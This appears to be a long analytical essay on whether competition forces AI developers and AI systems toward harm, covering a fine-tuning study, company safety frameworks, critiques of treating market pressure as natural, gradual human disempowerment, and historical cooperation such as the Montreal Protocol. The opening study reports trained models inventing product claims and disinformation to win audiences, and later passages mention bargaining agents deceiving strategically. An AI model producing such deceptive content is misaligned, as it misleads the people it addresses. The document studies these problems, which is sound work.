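| Social media | Qwen 7.5, Llama 2.4 | Disinformation | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
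| Social media | As above | Encourages unsafe acts | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The abstract presents these results as three trade-offs: 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The first two combine results from different training runs. The method that gave Llama its 6.3-point gain in sales raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, and the 14.0% increase came from the other method. The second trade-off combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and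 populism.

The percentages also make small changes look large. For Llama, 14% more misrepresentation means about 27 misleading pitches out of 1,024 instead of 23, a difference that could easily be chance. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much more convincing. Qwen also misrepresented products more often after training, although its sales barely improved.

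Some of the measures are crude. The disinformation test checks only for figures that are missing from the source, and the populism test checks for phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which an honest candidate might use. El and Zou checked a hundred of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand, though, and mostly agreed with them.

When they replaced the biographies with simple profiles of age, sex, education, income and place of residence, the trained models still won more often. On average, misrepresentation and populism rose by nearly a fifth. But disinformation did not change in the election task and rose by only 9% on social media, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The harm therefore depended on what the audience liked.

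El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, which is close to its win rate with the simulated customers. This is good evidence that a simulated audience can predict which pitch people will prefer at first sight, but it does not show that the false claims attracted them.

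The simulation also cannot show what happens after the sale. Its customers could not leave a bad review, complain to a regulator or return a watch case that turned out not to be silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to penalise invented claims. But they also point out that people may soon leave their shopping to AI assistants, which would make the simulated customers realistic.

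The experiment is also weaker evidence about competition than the paper's title suggests. During training, the two competing messages came from the same model and promoted the same product, so there was no rival firm. A monopolist that trained its advertising on customers' reactions could get the same result. Unlike Pilgrim and colleagues, El and Zou had no control group of models trained on randomly chosen messages. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data are harmless, as Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023, so some of the increase in harmful content may have come from the fine-tuning itself.

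Similar problems have appeared in other simulations. *Used Car Salesbots* (2026) describes strategic deception among bargaining AI agents. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reviews studies in which AI agents in marketplaces behaved worse when honesty conflicted with profit, and proposes that marketplace operators penalise dishonest agents through their reputations. Companies can also refuse to take part. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune one of OpenAI's models on campaign speeches, OpenAI's system rejected the job because it concerned elections, though it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

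### Safety promises under competition

The main evidence about AI companies concerns their safety frameworks, in which a company names dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and promises to test for them and hold back any model that lacks adequate safeguards. As The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) points out, each company sets its own thresholds, judges its own compliance and can change the rules.

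Some frameworks explicitly let a developer change its safety requirements in response to competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic had included a similar provision in the October 2024 version of its framework. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small in that situation.

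That reasoning is sensible for one company, but it makes everyone's safeguards depend on the least careful developer. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 5% chance of dropping a safeguard in a given year for its own reasons. If the others always match whoever drops it first, the chance that all five end up without it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The clauses permit companies to relax their safeguards but don't require it, so the real figure would depend on how readily companies used them.

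Companies have also weakened their safety promises. NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that, according to an outside review, leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, describes companies reversing their bans on military use and abandoning red lines. In the same week as NPR's report, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, published grades for nine companies. Anthropic scored highest, but AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that the industry as a whole was failing to deal with "existential" threats.

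None of this shows that competition was the cause. A company may also weaken a promise because it wants a government contract, because the promise turned out to be impractical or because it has changed its mind about the danger. Anthropic's record in early 2026 shows how hard it is to identify the cause. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that the company loosened its safety framework in February under competitive pressure. At around the same time, it kept another constraint, refusing to let the Pentagon use its technology for autonomous weapons, and lost an important customer when the Pentagon blacklisted it. A federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August.

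Voss also reports that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August 2026, after researchers rated the hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" under the company's own framework. Some business customers lost access in the middle of a task. If this account is right, OpenAI followed a voluntary framework even though doing so was expensive.

The companies behave as if holding back alone would hurt them, though they may have other motives too. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026, and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the voluntary safety commitments that six American companies signed later that month.

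### Two developers that held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. It gave access only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software.

Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A two-month delay costs a developer less when no rival has a comparable model to sell, so the case does not show what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to release one. The restriction may also have been good publicity, because customers learned from it how powerful the model was.

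Governments can make such decisions for companies. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the US government asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. OpenAI also limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, then released it publicly on 9 July. A company that holds back at a government's request has less reason to fear that a domestic rival will take advantage, because the government can ask the rival to do the same.

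The Chinese company Moonshot accepted a constraint without restricting access. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The commercial effect was probably mild, because few ordinary customers need a model that can attack computers. A measure that made the model worse at programming in general would have been a harder test. Moonshot published the model's weights (its parameters) on 4 November, and anyone who downloads them can try to train the missing skills back in.

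## Is the pressure natural, or made by law, ownership and policy?

Every AI company competes under rules that people wrote. Company law determines whom directors serve, contracts give investors claims on the company's profits, and governments decide which chips it may buy. Alexander and Hendrycks write much more about Moloch and natural selection than about who made these rules. Critics can therefore accuse them of naturalisation, which means presenting the result of human rules and choices as a fact of nature.

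People who make this charge can accept that developers are under pressure. Suppose a manager skips a safety test because a rival is about to skip it. The manager worries about the rival because shareholders can replace executives who lose market share, the law lets the rival sell an untested product, and the rival won't have to pay for most of the harm. Legislators could change each of these conditions. If we call the result evolution, we overlook these conditions and excuse the people who wrote the rules and profit from them. Alexander compares incentives to gravity, but these incentives depend partly on rules that people lobby for.

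### From Malthus to Darwin and back

In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus argued that unchecked population grows faster than the food supply, so poverty will always return. He was answering reformers who thought better institutions could end poverty, and he used the argument to attack the Poor Laws, England's system of relief. Darwin read Malthus in 1838 and found the mechanism he was looking for to explain how species change. If more animals are born than can survive, those with useful variations will tend to leave more descendants. In *On the Origin of Species* he described the struggle for existence as Malthus's doctrine applied to all animals and plants.

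Social thinkers soon borrowed the idea back. The philosopher Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, after reading Darwin. In an 1889 essay on wealth, the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie wrote that "we cannot evade" the law of competition, and that it was best for the race even when it was hard on individuals.

In an 1875 letter, Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, described what he called a conjuring trick. In his account, Darwinists had transferred the economists' doctrine of competition from society to nature, and other writers had then transferred it back and claimed to have proved that it was an eternal law of human society.

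The origin of Darwin's idea does not make it false, and biologists have since measured natural selection in many wild populations. Engels himself accepted evolution. He objected to applying the theory back to society, because a theory modelled on Victorian markets is not independent evidence about markets. That objection is fair against anyone who cites the likeness between firms and species as proof that one law governs both. It is weaker against Hendrycks's formal argument, because Lewontin's conditions don't include scarcity or struggle. A variant can spread in a population with plenty of food, as long as it spreads faster than the others.

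Peter Kropotkin, a Russian geographer and anarchist, thought the Darwinists had also misdescribed nature. In Siberia in the 1860s, he looked for bitter competition between animals of the same species and seldom found it. He saw animals struggling against blizzards and floods, and those that lived in groups coped best. His book *Mutual Aid* (1902) grew out of a reply to the biologist T. H. Huxley, who had compared the animal world to a gladiators' show. Kropotkin accepted natural selection but argued that it often favours the sociable. The historian Daniel Todes later showed that many Russian naturalists shared his doubts about Malthus, perhaps because they worked in a cold, thinly populated country, whereas Darwin had been impressed by the crowded tropics.

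Kropotkin found his own politics in nature as readily as Carnegie did, and modern biologists explain cooperation more carefully than he did. But his main observation still holds, because what selection favours depends on what the competitors are struggling against. An AI company has reason to hurry if its greatest danger is a faster rival, but reason to be careful if the greatest danger is a lawsuit or the loss of its licence.

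### Markets and rivalries that people made

Marx believed that competition was the product of one kind of society but still left individual employers little choice. In *Capital* (1867) he wrote that free competition subjects each capitalist to "external coercive laws", so how long people worked did not depend on whether their employer was kind.

His evidence included an 1863 petition in which twenty-six Staffordshire pottery firms, among them Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked the government to restrict child labour. The firms said that they deplored it, but that competition kept them from limiting children's hours voluntarily and that no agreement among manufacturers would solve the problem. Parliament extended the factory laws to potteries the following year.

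The potters were in a multipolar trap as clear as any of Alexander's examples, and understanding it did not free them. But a single national law restricted children's hours for all of them at once, and the potteries went on competing over price and design.

The economic historian Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that states had created the competitive market. "Laissez-faire was planned", he wrote. In England, Parliament enclosed common land, which left many people with nothing to sell but their labour. In 1834 it sharply restricted poor relief outside the workhouse, so that they had to sell it. In 1846 it repealed the Corn Laws, which exposed farmers to foreign competition. Polanyi thought the resistance to markets, such as factory laws and trade unions, had arisen without a plan.

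Historians dispute parts of this account, and people traded and worked for wages long before 1834. But the account is still good evidence that governments influence how hard people have to compete. A labourer who could turn down a bad job and claim relief was under less pressure than one who could not, although both lived in a market economy.

Alexander Wendt made a similar argument about states. Waltz's theory, described in the section on firms and states, derived rivalry from anarchy, the absence of a world government. In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), Wendt replied that anarchy alone does not determine whom a state fears. He later pointed out that five North Korean nuclear weapons would worry the United States more than 500 British ones. Wendt argued that states learn from one another's behaviour whether to expect attack or help, and concluded that looking after themselves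 at others' expense is an institution they have built up through practice.

Wendt allowed that one persistently aggressive state can force all the others to arm, especially if it appears before they have learned to trust one another. A single reckless AI developer could have the same effect on its rivals.

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, argued that states will eventually form one authority with a monopoly on legitimate violence, because individuals and groups struggle for recognition and because anarchy tends to make military technology and war ever more destructive. One can therefore consistently hold that people made a system of rivalry and that it will develop in a predictable direction. Wendt's prediction is almost the opposite of Alexander's, because Wendt expects rivalry between states to end itself.

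### The rules behind the AI race

The contest between AI companies depends on at least five kinds of rule.

| Rule | What it affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Company law | Whose interests directors must consider | Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit |
| Investors' claims | How much profit a company must aim for, and how soon | In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money; it removed the caps in 2025 |
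| Intellectual property | What a developer must pay for training data | In 2025 a judge let Anthropic train on books it had bought, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated ones |
| Export controls | Who can buy the best chips | The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 |
| Government procurement | Which constraints cost a company public contracts | The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to allow use in autonomous weapons |

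Critics sometimes exaggerate the legal pressure on companies. American courts give directors wide discretion and rarely punish them for decisions that cost shareholders money. Yet *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes Dominic Leggett's claim that where regulation is weak, companies can be "legally obliged to do harm to human welfare" if shareholders would benefit. Investors can apply pressure more directly. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank could have cut its planned funding for OpenAI by billions of dollars if the company had not restructured by the end of the year.

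Export controls are the clearest case of government policy determining which companies win. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, said in October 2025 that its share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. The American government had restricted what Nvidia could sell, and Chinese regulators had discouraged companies from buying the chips it was still allowed to offer. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers gained the customers, although Nvidia's chips had not become worse than theirs. In the terms of the Price equation, Nvidia's fitness in China collapsed while its rivals' rose, which is accurate but leaves out the two governments that caused the change.

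The chip case concerns which company won. Liability rules, which determine who pays for harm, can also decide whether a constraint is an advantage. In an invented example, two insurers use AI to settle claims at a cost of $1 per claim. One lets the AI decide alone, and it makes mistakes on 4% of claims. The other pays people to check the AI's decisions, which adds $4 in wages and $1 in payroll tax per claim and reduces mistakes to 1%. Each mistake costs a customer $200, so the average harm per claim is $8 without checks and $2 with them.

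| Rule | Insurer's cost without checks | Insurer's cost with checks | Cheaper insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers pay for none of the harm | $1.00 | $6.00 | Unchecked |
| They pay for three-quarters of it | $7.00 | $7.50 | Unchecked |
| They pay for three-quarters, with no payroll tax | $7.00 | $6.50 | Checked |
| They pay for all of it | $9.00 | $8.00 | Checked |

If customers choose mainly by price, the market will favour the cheaper insurer under every rule, so competition eliminates human checks under the first two rules and rewards them under the last two. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers of people pay taxes and follow safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. In the example, removing the tax on wages is enough to change which insurer wins.

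### Critics of Silicon Valley on competition

The best-known critics of naturalisation in AI target Silicon Valley or the AI safety movement, but none directly addresses Alexander's or Hendrycks's argument about competition.

The most widely read of these critiques is *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017). It discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI system that is told to pick strawberries and covers the whole earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technologists find this story plausible because their own companies behave the same way. He argues that the imaginary system does what every start-up wishes it could do, growing exponentially and destroying its competitors "until it's achieved an absolute monopoly". *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About* (Klein, 2023) recalls a 2021 interview in which Chiang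 said that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism".

Some of this is close to Alexander. Chiang writes that capitalism makes people replace their own judgement of what is good with "whatever the market decides". But he worries most about a lack of competition. He calls the dominance of Google, Facebook and Amazon "profoundly anticompetitive", and he wants such companies to recognise the consequences of their behaviour. The Staffordshire potters already recognised the consequences of theirs and still could not act alone. A dominant company has less of an excuse, because it can accept a costly constraint without losing its customers to a rival.

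Alexander replied a month later on Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies resemble the AI systems people fear, and said this is because both are optimisation processes. Evolution optimises for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for votes, regardless of what else people value. But he denied that the resemblance makes AI safe, just as the resemblance between fusion power plants and stars doesn't mean that the plants will never exist. He added that the theory came from Bostrom in Oxford and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley took it up later.

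In the comments, a reader called komponisto objected that Chiang was arguing about capitalism rather than AI. Chiang's essay supports both readings. He says that the sincerity of these fears doesn't make the threat real, but Alexander has the better argument here, because a fear can be both a projection and correct. However, Alexander's answer doesn't address the role of rules. Even if firms under capitalism always pursue money, legislators and courts help decide what earns money.

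The technology critic Evgeny Morozov (2023) comes closer to arguing that competitive pressure is wrongly presented as natural. In *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, he describes an ideology he calls "A.G.I.-ism", which treats AGI as inevitable and, once it is safe, as good for everyone. He traces it to neoliberalism, whose architects were "fascinated with privatization, competition and free trade", and to Margaret Thatcher's slogan that there is no alternative to the market. He thinks both ideologies prefer adapting to reality over transforming it. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was nervous about how quickly institutions could adapt to AI, Morozov asked why institutions should only adapt.

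Morozov's example of the ride-hailing company Uber shows how misleading market success can be. Uber offered itself to cities as a substitute for public transport, with fares so low that its investors absorbed billions of dollars in losses. Fares rose when the investors later wanted a return. Uber's early growth therefore reflected a subsidy rather than fitness. In another essay, *Can AI Break Out of Panglossian Neoliberalism?*, Morozov attacks the belief that people already live in the best of all possible worlds and must leave their technological infrastructure to the market.

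Alexander and Hendrycks do not hold that belief. Both expect unrestrained competition to end in disaster, and Alexander rejects Land's advice to obey the laws of nature. Morozov's complaint about missing alternatives applies better to Alexander than to Hendrycks, who recommends regulation and treaties. Alexander writes far more about a Gardener over the entire universe than about company law or public ownership. Morozov's own proposal is a government "Manhattan Project for culture and education", which would spend public money on developing people's intelligence instead of on machines. He does not explain how a country that chose this would fare against one that built AGI.

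Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, attribute the race to build AGI to the beliefs of the people who started it. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) argues that the goal of building AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Its title uses their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres writes that the race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". They say little about competition as a cause. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation between them, Torres mentions "this race right now to the bottom" in passing. Gebru recalls that people with these beliefs were on the fringe of AI research about ten years earlier. By the time of the conversation, they were at the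 forefront of its funding, and effective altruists had given Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars.

If Gebru and Torres are right, the race began because a few people chose to start it, not because of competition. This usefully corrects accounts in which AGI simply evolves, but it doesn't explain why other companies joined. Microsoft's managers could fear losing customers to a rival with better AI even if they had no interest in colonising space. Ordinary incentives like this could keep the race going even after the people whose beliefs may have started it had left.

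The sociologist Mark Carrigan comes closest to criticising Alexander's own vocabulary, in *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse...* (2023). He objects that the physicist Max Tegmark avoided the subject of capitalism in an interview and said instead that "Moloch is tricking us" into racing. Carrigan observes that Tegmark sometimes uses Moloch as a synonym for competition between firms, but at other times as a mystical force that explains away people's own motives. The criticism is fair to Tegmark's words but does not apply to Alexander, who meant the demon only as an image. Alexander also considered whether Moloch is capitalism, and called capitalism "a big piece" of it but not the whole.

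### How well do the replies work?

A defender of the general argument can answer that it is conditional. Economists who predict that a rent ceiling will cause a housing shortage do not imply that rent ceilings are natural. Similarly, Alexander predicts what happens under sufficiently intense competition, and Hendrycks allows that coordination could prevent it. This reply works for their careful statements, but less well when the only condition they name is "competition", because that word doesn't tell a reader whether to change liability law, investors' claims or something else. It also does not address Alexander's claim that people will change their incentives only when they have an incentive to, which implies that legislators are governed by incentives too.

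Defenders can also say that a pressure people created is still a pressure. Marx would have agreed, and the potters' petition shows why. An employer in 1863 who understood that Parliament could change the law still had to stay in business until it did. This fully answers anyone who infers that companies are free to ignore competition because it is artificial, but it gives no reason to think that the pressure is permanent.

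Traps also arise without markets. Trees in a forest grow tall trunks because their neighbours do, and the biologist Richard Dawkins points out that they would all receive as much light, and use less energy, if they all stayed short. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet over about three decades its whaling fleets killed some 180,000 more whales than they reported, far beyond what the stocks could sustain. Planners set targets by the size of the catch, paid crews bonuses for exceeding them and then raised the targets. These cases refute the view that destructive competition is unique to capitalism. The whaling case also supports the critics, though, because a different bonus scheme would have given the crews different incentives.

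The most serious reply is Bostrom's point that rules also have to survive competition between states. A country that taxes AI or makes developers pay for harm may fall behind a less scrupulous rival. *Technological Change and the International System*, a study of two centuries of data, supports part of this reply. It found that countries adopted new technology faster when power was spread more evenly among states, and that government policies to promote adoption were related to concern about foreign competition. A recent example may be the European Commission's proposal in November 2025 to delay the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems by up to sixteen months, partly to help European companies compete.

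The same findings count against treating this pressure as a constant of nature, because it rose and fell with the distribution of power. Competition between states doesn't always favour the loosest rules either. The legal scholar Anu Bradford describes a counterforce she calls the Brussels effect. A company selling in a large, strict market may find it cheaper to follow that market's rules everywhere than to make two versions of its product. After the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018, for instance, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide. The effect only reaches products that need access to European customers, so it gives Europe no influence over another country's military AI.

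### When institutions no longer need people

The reply about competing states assumes that governments would protect people if their rivals let them. Kulveit and colleagues explain why governments might also lose interest in doing so. The process, which they call gradual disempowerment, only requires companies and governments to keep replacing people with AI whenever AI does the job better. It doesn't require a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a system that plots against anyone.

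Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people for two reasons. People influence them openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people, who do the work, pay the taxes and serve in the army. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. A government that neglects its people therefore damages its own revenue, and its soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than elections do, but is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

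If AI did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. A government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and use machines as police. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income and are often less responsive to citizens whose taxes they do not need.

Reform in one area could create a problem in another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can buy food, but they rely for it on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". They also expect companies to spend some of their AI profits on lobbying against such taxes and on persuading the public that AI should replace people.

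Companies that insist on strict human oversight may lose to competitors that give it up. Countries that forgo some of AI's benefits to protect their citizens may also fall behind, so people could end up with the least influence in the strongest economies. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps unless countries coordinate. They cite Morgan MacInnes and others, who concluded from research on the history of states that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

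Kulveit and colleagues answer the charge of treating man-made pressure as natural much better than an appeal to evolution does. They name the rules involved, including taxes on labour and the legal rights of companies, and explain why the people in charge might stop maintaining the good ones. Whether their answer succeeds depends on how much of people's influence comes from being needed.

History gives mixed evidence that being needed protects people. It protects them only if they can also refuse to cooperate. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers and used violence to keep them working. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that a shortage of labour can encourage serfdom, because landowners have more to gain from tying workers to the land. Kulveit and colleagues cite Agustina Paglayan's research on public schools as evidence that states educate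 people because they need them. But Paglayan found that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil conflicts in order to teach obedience.

People also don't always lose their influence when nobody needs their work. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments are reluctant to cut their pensions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Political scientists disagree about how typical Norway is. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy, but a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over longer periods, found no such effect. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that all these countries still rely on human officials, soldiers and workers, many of whom have elderly parents. The evidence suggests that strong institutions can outlast the conditions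 that produced them, but it doesn't show for how long.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that accounts in which humans gradually lose power also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That progress requires chip factories, power stations and enormous investment, which a society might not keep providing if most people were losing their income. Unemployed voters could elect a government that restricted AI, and companies could lose the customers who pay for it. Kulveit and colleagues expect businesses to trade increasingly with one another's AI systems instead, which would keep the investment going, but nobody has seen an economy that works this way.

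Carlsmith's distinction between workers and the values that direct them suggests another way out. If every citizen had a capable and loyal AI adviser, people could notice that they were losing influence and organise against it, even if their own labour was worth nothing. Kulveit and colleagues propose such advisers but do not think loyal systems would be enough, because a company's AI can serve its owner faithfully while the owner gives in to competitive pressure. The advisers would help most if they also helped their users reach agreements with one another.

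The pressure on a country that protects its citizens may also be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues' word "displaced" implies. Suppose such a country grows at 4% a year while a rival that starts at the same size grows at 6%. After twenty years its share of their combined output will have fallen from 50% to about 41%, but its economy will have more than doubled. If this happened to people within an economy, Kulveit and colleagues would call it relative disempowerment, as distinct from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer meet their basic needs. A country in relative decline can keep its laws for as long as it can defend itself and buy what it needs. If AI gives the rival a decisive military advantage, the country is in much greater danger, and only an agreement that binds the rival or a defence that can stop it would protect those laws.

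## When have competitors agreed to hold back, and did it last?

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the best-known case that people who share a resource will ruin it. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), he imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it, while every herder bears part of the damage from overgrazing. If an extra cow earns its owner $100 but costs each of 50 herders, including the owner, $3 in lost grass, the owner gains $97 and the other 49 lose $147 between them. Each herder has the same reason to add another cow until the grass is gone. Alexander's fish farmers face the same problem.

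Hardin, whose main concern was population growth, also used selection to argue that appealing to people's consciences to have fewer children would backfire. Those who complied would leave fewer descendants than those who didn't, so if children tend to share their parents' attitudes, conscience would become rarer in each generation. He wanted to rely instead on "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and laws.

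Nobody in Hardin's story decides who may use the pasture or how many cows they may bring. Real herders often set such rules, and in 1998 Hardin wrote that his biggest mistake had been to leave out the word "unmanaged". By then the political scientist Elinor Ostrom had compared commons around the world, work that later won her a Nobel prize. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes people who had looked after shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries without a private owner or a central government in charge.

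### A pasture with rules

One of Ostrom's cases is the Swiss village of Törbel, which the anthropologist Robert Netting studied in the 1970s. Families there own their fields and hay meadows but share the high pastures where their cows graze in summer. In 1483 the villagers founded an association to manage the shared land. A rule from 1517 says no family may send more cows up the mountain than it can feed through the winter. Because winter hay comes mostly from private meadows, a family cannot graze more cows in summer without first acquiring more land. Outsiders who buy land in the village do not get grazing rights with it.

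The rule is also easy to enforce. Villagers count the cows when they go up, because each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on how many it sends. A local official may fine families that send too many, and keeps half of each fine. That payment solves a second commons problem, since everyone benefits from having a guard but would rather someone else did the work. The rule was still in force when Netting arrived, more than 450 years after the villagers adopted it.

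Ostrom found eight features that long-lived commons tend to share:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more.
3. Most of the people who have to follow the rules can help to change them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
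6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets users make their own rules.
8. In large systems, small groups run their own affairs within bigger organisations.

Old commons alone would be weak evidence for this list because, as Alchian argued about old companies, we also need to know how many similar ones failed. So Ostrom also studied failures. At Mawelle in Sri Lanka, fishers took turns to cast large nets from the beach, which divided the catch fairly. But they let the number of nets grow until most earned very little, and officials stopped enforcing a legal limit after local people used political connections against it. At Bodrum in Turkey, trawlers and tourism brought in several new groups of fishers, and no organisation could bind them all. In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of commons and found good support for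 Ostrom's principles.

Ostrom's evidence refutes Hardin's argument as a general rule, but it comes mostly from small groups whose members expect to deal with one another for decades. She doubted that their success would carry over to global problems. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), she and four colleagues pointed out that more participants make rules harder to agree on and enforce, and that a treaty binds only the states that accept it, so each can hold out for better terms. They added that people have less time to learn from their mistakes because technology and populations now change so fast. With only one planet, people also cannot try out different global rules and copy the ones that work, as villages can.

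### The Montreal Protocol

Some global agreements have nevertheless worked. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere, which blocks radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They soon agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

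Every country has since ratified the treaty, and together they have eliminated about 99% of ozone-depleting substances. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it did not face a multipolar trap. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying with the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. That is more than sixty times the cost, so the conclusion holds even if the agency greatly overestimated the benefits.

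Substitutes were also cheaper than industry had expected, and some electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with little more than soap and water. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986, expecting to be able to sell the alternatives.

Countries with less to gain from the treaty needed other reasons to join. Members banned imports of CFCs from non-members, and later of products such as refrigerators that contained them. The economist Scott Barrett argues that this made joining more attractive with every new member. In an invented example, a country saves $10 million a year by staying out but loses $500,000 in trade for each member, so it does better by joining once there are more than 20 members. Negotiators reduced the risk of a slow start by delaying the treaty's entry into force until at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds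 of world consumption, had ratified it. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and a fund paid for their new equipment. China and India joined only after the others had agreed to create the fund.

The treaty later survived a serious case of cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by about 25% since 2012. Investigators found Chinese factories using it to make foam, and researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen most of the way back. Scientists could detect the problem without inspecting factories because the gas had reached instruments abroad, but about six years passed between the start of the increase and the published report.

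### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention lacked almost all of these advantages. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop germ weapons in 1969. The convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, came into force in 1975, with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union as its custodians. It provided for no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

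The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. An organisation called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, employed tens of thousands of people at its height, and a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in wartime. Soviet scientists also worked on plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

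Detection failed because vaccine and weapons laboratories look much alike and can use the same equipment. Soviet officials also found it hard to believe that the Americans had stopped, and without inspections the United States could not have proved that it had. The lack of verification may therefore have encouraged cheating as well as hidden it. Governments negotiated an inspection system from 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would still miss cheats and might expose commercial and defence secrets.

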